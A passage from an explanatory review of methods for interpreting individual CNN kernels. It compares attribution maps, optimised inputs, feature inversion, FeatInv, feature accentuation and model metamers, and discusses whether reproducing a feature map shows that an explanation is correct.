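| People can't name the feature | Bau and colleagues, AlexNet | Mostly gets easier |
| People can't predict which photograph activates the kernel | Borowski and colleagues, InceptionV1; Zimmermann and colleagues, nine models | No clear trend in most models, easier in two |
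| People can't predict the effect of covering an area | Zimmermann and colleagues, InceptionV1 | Too few kernels to tell |
| People can't read one explanation image | Zhuang and colleagues, VGG-16, by eye | Seems harder, but without measurements |

The naming and prediction results contradict a general claim that deeper kernels are harder for people to understand, but not the narrower observation by Zhuang and colleagues, because participants in these experiments didn't interpret attribution maps or optimised inputs for kernels at different depths. In the closest test, a small rating task, Borowski and colleagues asked people how intuitively synthetic images explained natural ones for three hand-picked kernels, from a low, a middle and a high layer. People disagreed so much that the average rating was neutral, and three kernels are too few to reveal a trend.

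## Does reproducing the feature map show that an explanation is correct?

We can test an explanation image without a human judge by feeding it back to the network. If the image reproduces the kernel's original feature map, its contents are enough to cause that response. A highlighted region doesn't show this, because an attribution map can correctly mark the ball on the lawn without containing anything that would make the orange kernel respond.

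A correct explanation may need more than that, so it helps to separate three properties of the content that an explanation keeps:

- **Sufficient:** an image containing only this content gives the same feature map.
- **Necessary:** removing this content from the photograph changes the feature map.
- **Complete:** the content includes every feature in the photograph that can affect the response. (This is different from the completeness of attribution scores, which only have to add up to the output.)

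Reproducing the feature map tests whether an input is sufficient to produce it. Zhuang and colleagues go further and suggest that their optimised inputs may contain "more complete and specific" information than attribution maps. But an image can reproduce a feature map without being either complete or specific.

### The unedited photograph passes the test

The original photograph reproduces the feature map perfectly, since it produced that map. But it doesn't explain what a kernel detects, because it still contains every feature and is the same for every kernel. A good reproduction score is therefore informative only if the method has also removed other content from the photograph.

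Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, dealt with this problem directly. Their method searches for a mask, m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask keeps the photograph where m is 1 and replaces it with a background where m is 0:

```
edited image  =  m × photograph  +  (1 − m) × background

loss  =  ‖f(edited image) − f(photograph)‖²  +  α × (average of m)
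```

Here f gives all the responses in one layer, and the background is plain grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the photograph. Du and colleagues point out that the first term is zero if m is 1 everywhere. The second term therefore penalizes every pixel the mask keeps. Suppose the ball covers 10% of the photograph and is enough to produce the layer's responses. Keeping only the ball instead of the whole photograph then reduces the loss from α to 0.1α.

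Du and colleagues matched the output of the last pooling layer, which in AlexNet has 6 × 6 positions and 256 channels. This layer responds to every object, so the mask for a photograph of a zebra and an elephant highlighted both animals. They then adjusted the mask to favour one category. You could explain a single kernel by matching only its feature map.

A mask keeps or discards each pixel as a whole, so a mask that keeps the ball's orange also keeps its stripes and outline. An area penalty cannot remove this limitation, because a smaller mask improves localisation but not specificity. Optimising the pixels themselves, as Zhuang and colleagues do, can separate features within a region, but it can also create features that were not in the photograph.

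### A reproduced response can hide a feature

Suppose a photograph contains an orange patch that activates a kernel with strength 5 and a striped patch that activates it with strength 4. The kernel might add the two strengths, or it might return only the larger one, as max-pooling does within a window.

| What the image keeps | Kernel that adds the strengths | Kernel that returns the larger strength |
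|---|---|---|
| Orange and stripes | 9 | 5 |
| Orange only | 5 | 5 |
| Stripes only | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An image with only the orange patch gives 5 instead of 9 for the kernel that adds the strengths, so the test correctly shows that something is missing. The same image exactly reproduces the response of the kernel that returns the larger strength, so a reader would conclude that this kernel detects orange and would not expect it to respond with 4 to stripes alone.

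The image is arguably still a correct local explanation, since the stripes made no difference to the response to this photograph, but it doesn't support a global claim about what the kernel detects. Removing the orange patch from the photograph would reveal the problem, because the response would fall only to 4 instead of 0. But as with occlusion, removing either patch would change nothing if both patches had a strength of 5.

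An optimised input could even show the wrong feature. If the kernel's response is proportional to contrast, increasing the contrast of the stripes by 25% raises their strength from 4 to 5. An image with only these stronger stripes then reproduces the response exactly. If stripes activate fewer of the layer's other kernels than orange does, the suppression loss is lower for this image, even though the response to the photograph came from the orange patch.

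### Suppressing kernels that share a feature

Suppressing the other kernels is supposed to make the explanation specific, but it can remove the feature that caused the response. In the earlier example of the two colour kernels, the search may replace orange, which activates both, with red, which activates only one, even if the photograph contains no red.

Sometimes there is no such alternative. Suppose kernel B responds exactly as the chosen kernel does to every image, and accounts for a share b of the other kernels' total activity on the photograph. If an image contains only the shared feature, at a fraction s of its original strength, the losses are

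```
preservation  =  1 − s
suppression   =  b × s
total         =  (1 − s)  +  α × b × s
```

leaving out regularisation. The total changes steadily with s, so the search either keeps the feature at full strength or removes it entirely, depending on whether α × b is below or above 1. With α = 1 and other kernels also active on the photograph, it keeps the feature. B then remains active, and the measured error on the other kernels is higher than zero even though the image is correct. The image that suppresses the other kernels most is therefore not always the best explanation.

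### What keeps a reconstructed image natural

Researchers searched for images that produce given responses before they applied the idea to single kernels. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) reconstructed photographs from all the responses in one layer of a network closely based on AlexNet. The reconstruction started from random noise and used no forward-pass information from the layers below, so everything specific to the photograph had to come from the chosen layer.

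Mahendran and Vedaldi's loss compares the layer's responses with the original ones and adds two penalties that favour natural images. One keeps pixel values in a normal range. The other, based on total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. They tried three strengths of this smoothness penalty, each ten times the previous one, on 100 photographs. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of the average difference between the layer's responses to two photographs.

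| Layer | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Final layer | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The smoother images reproduce the responses less accurately, but Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred the strong penalty for the fifth convolution and every layer above it because it made the images easier to interpret. With a much weaker penalty, the images matched the responses very accurately but had "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

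With suitable penalties, the images reconstructed from convolutional layers looked like blurred versions of the photograph. Images from the deepest layers sometimes contained several copies of a flamingo or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed images from only some of a layer's channels. The network's early layers have two groups of channels. Reconstructions from one group showed mainly broad areas of colour, while those from the other showed fine differences in brightness. Reconstructing from one group at a time is a step towards explaining individual kernels, although each group contains many of them.

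Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the reconstruction. It recovered colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the predicted category probabilities. Some of that detail may come from what the second network learned about photographs in general. If most lemons in its training pictures were yellow, it could colour a lemon yellow even when the features it was given did not record the lemon's colour.

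This question matters more for recent image generators, which can add convincing detail. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. They kept its weights fixed and trained an additional network to steer it with a classifier's last feature maps before the final pooling step. They wanted to find a natural image that produces similar feature maps, rather than recover the exact photograph. They tested 10,000 photographs on three classifiers: two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer, SwinV2.

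| Classifier | Cosine similarity of responses | Same top category as the photograph | Photograph's top category among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |

The images look natural and usually keep the category, but they don't reproduce the feature maps closely. A cosine similarity of 0.40 means that, even after the best rescaling, about 84% of the squared response remains unmatched at a typical position. Neukirch and colleagues argue that some responses matter less to the classifier than others, so the classifier's output may be a better measure of success. That may be true when explaining a category, but when explaining a kernel, the missing responses could be the ones you want to explain. You also can't tell from the quality of the image which parts came from the feature maps and which from the generator.

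Feature accentuation starts from the photograph and exaggerates the chosen feature. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, maximise

response(image) − λ × ‖f(image) − f(photograph)‖

where f gives the responses in an early layer. The first term strengthens the kernel's response, and the second keeps the image similar to the photograph. The search also crops the image randomly at each step. The method doesn't try to reproduce the original response, and feeding its image back should give a stronger one.

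Accentuation can also add a feature that the original image lacks. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the score for "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the photograph strongly lowered that score. They therefore recommend using an attribution map, scaled across many photographs, to hide changes where the original feature was weak or absent. The accentuated image then depends on the attribution method again.

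Hamblin and colleagues checked whether the network processes accentuated images normally by correlating the responses at each layer with those for natural images of the same category. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with the natural images than the natural images did with each other. But they note that an accentuated image can activate paths used by other images of the category rather than those used by the original photograph. An accentuated image can therefore be typical of its category without explaining the network's response to that photograph.

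Hamblin and colleagues asked people to predict which of two new images would strongly activate a feature. People were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with photographs that strongly activate the feature, and 50.3% with no explanation. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation helped significantly (p = 0.021). However, its advantage over photographs is small, and it is uncertain because the standard errors are about 5 percentage points.

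### Exact matches that people can't recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated model metamers, which are images that differ from a photograph but produce nearly the same responses at a chosen layer of a network. They started from noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps to match all the responses in that layer. They deliberately left out penalties for unnatural images, because these would hide differences between the networks and human vision.

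They also counted a match as successful only if three measures of similarity were higher than for any of a million random pairs of training images and the network assigned the metamer to the same category as the photograph. The matches were generally very close, with correlations near 1.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot of the same task, people recognised 88.8% of natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. People could fully recognise metamers from the early layers of most networks. Their accuracy fell with depth and came close to chance at the last layers, although the networks still recognised the metamers. This fall in accuracy occurred for all ten standard networks in the main experiments. According to *Model Metamers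 Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the networks included VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16.

Adding the penalties that Mahendran and Vedaldi had used made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than photographs. It also made the responses harder to match. With the strongest smoothness penalty at the first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 images met the criteria.

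Training made a larger difference. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on images with small changes designed to mislead them, and people recognised these networks' metamers significantly more often. A version of AlexNet with smoother downsampling also had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers. Some of the difficulty in recognising metamers therefore comes from the particular network rather than from depth alone.

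Other networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 too, which suggests that the metamers contained patterns specific to that network. With FeatInv images based on ResNet-50's feature maps, however, ConvNeXt and SwinV2 chose the photograph's top category 60% and 65% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50 itself did.

Matching several networks at once can also produce recognisable images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers from late layers looked natural when the search used a group of convolutional networks, but were unrecognisable when it used a single network. But an explanation of one network should include the patterns that only that network responds to, and matching a group would tend to remove them.

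### Why an exact match can be unreadable

A simple kernel shows how noise can survive a perfect match. Suppose it adds two neighbouring pixels, and both are 0.5 in the photograph. The search starts from random values of 0.9 and 0.3:

```
                    left pixel   right pixel   response
photograph             0.5           0.5          1.0
random start           0.9           0.3          1.2
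after the search       0.8           0.2          1.0
```

Both pixels affect the response equally, so the search lowers them by the same amount. This corrects their sum but leaves the 0.6 difference between them that came from the random start. The result reproduces the response exactly but contains a sharp edge that the photograph doesn't have.

As with checkerboard noise, the regularisation loss that Zhuang and colleagues use would not remove this edge, but a smoothness penalty would favour the photograph. Starting the search from the photograph would avoid the edge, but the photograph's irrelevant details could survive instead. An optimised input may therefore look natural partly because of where the search started.

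Deep layers are more invariant, so a search that starts from noise is even less likely to find an image that looks like a photograph. If two images match at one layer, they match at all later layers, and so do their final category scores, but earlier layers can still respond to them quite differently.

Every metamer for a whole layer also closely reproduces the feature map of each kernel in it. The human experiment therefore shows that an image can reproduce a single kernel's feature map almost perfectly without people being able to recognise what the image shows. But people may be able to identify a kernel's feature without recognising an object. For example, an image for an orange kernel could clearly show orange and no recognisable object. Metamers also keep the layer's other kernels active, while Zhuang and colleagues try to suppress them, so the optimised inputs from Zhuang and colleagues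 may be easier or harder to interpret than metamers.

| Method | What the image has to match | What keeps it natural |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting a layer | All responses in the layer | Penalties on extreme pixels and sharp changes |
| Guided feature inversion | All responses in the last pooling layer | Pixels taken from the photograph |
| Optimised input for a kernel | One feature map, with the others near zero | A penalty on pixel values and probably the starting photograph |
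| FeatInv | The last feature maps, approximately | A trained image generator |
| Feature accentuation | Early responses to the photograph, with one feature strengthened | The starting photograph, the early-layer match and random crops |
| Model metamers | All responses in the chosen layer | Nothing, on purpose |

### Comparing explanations on five tests

Reproducing the feature map is most useful alongside tests of the properties it doesn't measure. The table compares the original photograph, an attribution map and an optimised input. The reproduction scores are the average SSIM values that Zhuang and colleagues report for the five blocks of VGG-16.

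| Test | Original photograph | Attribution map | Optimised input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation: does it show where the evidence lies? | No, it keeps everything | Often, at least roughly | Mostly the same region as the attribution maps, judged by eye |
| Reproduction: does it give the original feature map? | Perfectly | Poorly to moderately, 0.11–0.58 | Well, 0.77–0.92 |
| Specificity: does it change when the kernel changes? | No | Often only slightly | Yes in the one pair shown, but the suppression loss encourages this |
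| Naturalness: does it look like a photograph? | Yes | No, it is a map of scores | Not guaranteed |
| Consistency: does it show the same feature across photographs? | It doesn't isolate a feature | Depends on the method | Yes for a few colour kernels |

The photograph does best on both reproduction and naturalness, so even these two tests together can't identify a good explanation. Consistency can't either, since a method that returned the same picture for every kernel would be perfectly consistent but would fail the specificity test.

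A correct explanation can also be inconsistent across photographs. One InceptionV1 kernel responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so a correct explanation of it should show a cat's face in one photograph and the front of a car in another. A low consistency score could therefore mean either that the method is unreliable or that the kernel is polysemantic. You could tell which by adding each feature separately to a new photograph and checking whether the kernel responds to it.
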